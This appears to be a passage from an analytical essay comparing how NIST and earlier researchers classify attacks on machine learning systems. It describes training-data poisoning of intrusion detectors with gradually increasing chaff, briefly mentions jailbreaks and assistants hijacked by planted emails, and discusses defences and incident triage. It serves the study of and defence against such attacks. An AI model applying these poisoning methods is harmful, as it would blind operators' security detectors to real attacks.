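One attack targets systems that detect cyberattacks against industrial plants. The signals from a plant's sensors drift over time, so operators often retrain these detectors on data collected while the plant is running. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being collected. The detector then learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses a real attack.

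Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability poisoning, but by their own definitions it looks more like an integrity violation, since the detector fails at its intended task and gives the answer the attacker wants. In the earlier notation, T is the set of sensor readings during the real attack, and the chosen output t is "normal". The attacker has no reason to want the detector to fail on any other readings.

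Huang and colleagues describe a very similar attack and classify it as a violation of integrity. The target was a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a large network and raised an alarm at unusual volumes. The attacker planned to flood one part of the network after the detector was trained. During training, they added extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood would take. This taught the detector that large swings on that route were normal, so the flood stood out less.

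The attacker could also add the chaff gradually. The researchers tested weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. After ten increases, the amount of chaff would be about 1.1 times the original at 1% and about four times at 15%. Faster increases made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

This attacker steers the detector in order to disrupt the network. Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different systems. The NIST classification may have a similar explanation, because an attack on an industrial plant could stop the plant from working. But the guide's categories are supposed to describe what happens to the machine learning system, and the detector keeps running.

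For a defender, a detector that has learned to ignore some real attacks poses a problem much closer to a backdoor than to a general loss of accuracy, although one could also argue that such a detector is useless and therefore unavailable. Its operators would see no alarms and would have no reason to switch it off. The standard performance figures, which usually reveal availability poisoning, would not show a problem unless the test data included the kind of attacks the detector had learned to ignore.

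### Two purposes or more categories

The division into two purposes is easy to apply to new kinds of system. For example, reprogramming is clearly steering, even though the NIST index has no entry for it. The division also helps a company guess which attacks its ordinary monitoring will miss, because a steering attacker usually tries to keep the system working for everyone else.

Purpose may be less helpful for choosing a defence. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested a defence for each kind of attack in their scheme, and the suggestions hardly differed between integrity and availability. Against causative attacks of either kind, they proposed regularisation, which discourages a model from becoming too complicated. Training then chooses the model f that minimises

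Σ L(f(x_i), y_i) + λ J(f)

where the sum is the loss on the training examples, J(f) measures how complicated the model is, and λ sets how much that matters. A larger λ gives poisoned examples less influence, but it gives honest examples less influence as well.

The defenses they suggested depended more on an attack's scope. They proposed adding some randomness to the boundary between "normal" and "intrusion", but only against targeted attacks. An attacker who needs to move the boundary past one particular input has to do more work if they don't know exactly where it is. Randomness is less of an obstacle to an attacker who would accept errors on almost any input.

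Barreno and colleagues called their proposals speculative, and the evidence from later cases is mixed. The defence that tests each new email before the filter learns from it caught dictionary emails but missed most focused ones, and this difference again seems to come from the attacks' scope. But with AI assistants, the attacker's purpose clearly matters. Blocking an agent from sending data to unknown addresses can stop a theft, but it won't stop a planted problem from using up thousands of tokens.

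Privacy violations need their own category because a system can leak information without being disrupted or steered. Huang and colleagues also call them qualitatively different from the other violations and discuss them separately.

A jailbreak is a form of steering, so the case for a separate misuse category is weaker if attacks are classified only by what the attacker gets the system to do. The case is stronger if the classification is meant to guide the response, because a single steering category hides a difference in how the company should treat the user. The company has to protect a user whose assistant is hijacked by a planted email, but it may have to investigate a user who gets round a safety filter.

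More categories don't remove the overlaps, however, since the NIST guide has four objectives and still repeats many techniques.

### When the attacker's intent is unknown

The schemes also differ in whether they classify attacks by intent or by effect. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property that the attacker seeks to violate. Barreno and colleagues define violations by their results, such as an intrusion that the detector labels "normal". Intent and effect usually coincide in an experiment because the researchers know what they were trying to do, but a company investigating an incident may see only the effect.

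Some of the effect is easy to measure. Suppose a company finds that its safety filter wrongly refused 40 requests in one day, and that 30 of them came from a customer who sends 1% of the traffic. If errors were spread evenly across traffic, that customer would average 0.4 of the 40. The errors are clearly concentrated, so the company knows something about their scope. But it can't tell from these numbers whether somebody wanted to shut the customer out or the customer is a chemistry firm whose ordinary vocabulary sets off the filter.

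Real incidents can be just as ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case from ATLAS in which somebody submitted similar but not identical samples from a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform. This caused VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to misclassify that family. The same error looks like steering if the attacker wanted the ransomware to avoid detection, but is closer to disruption if they wanted security companies to stop trusting the service's labels.

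Even when an attacker's intent is known, it may have several layers. The spammer behind a dictionary attack makes a filter block legitimate mail, hoping that the user will switch it off, and gains nothing if the user doesn't react. Huang and colleagues also mention a dishonest business owner who causes the same immediate effect so that a competitor loses orders sent by email, which works only if the user doesn't notice.

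It therefore seems sensible to record the effect and the suspected purpose separately. When a filter blocks legitimate mail, the company can first record that effect, then go back to an earlier version of the filter and look for unusual messages in the training data. If those messages contain an entire dictionary, somebody probably wanted to make the filter useless. If they contain the names of one supplier's products and employees, the company has good reason to suspect a focused attack.
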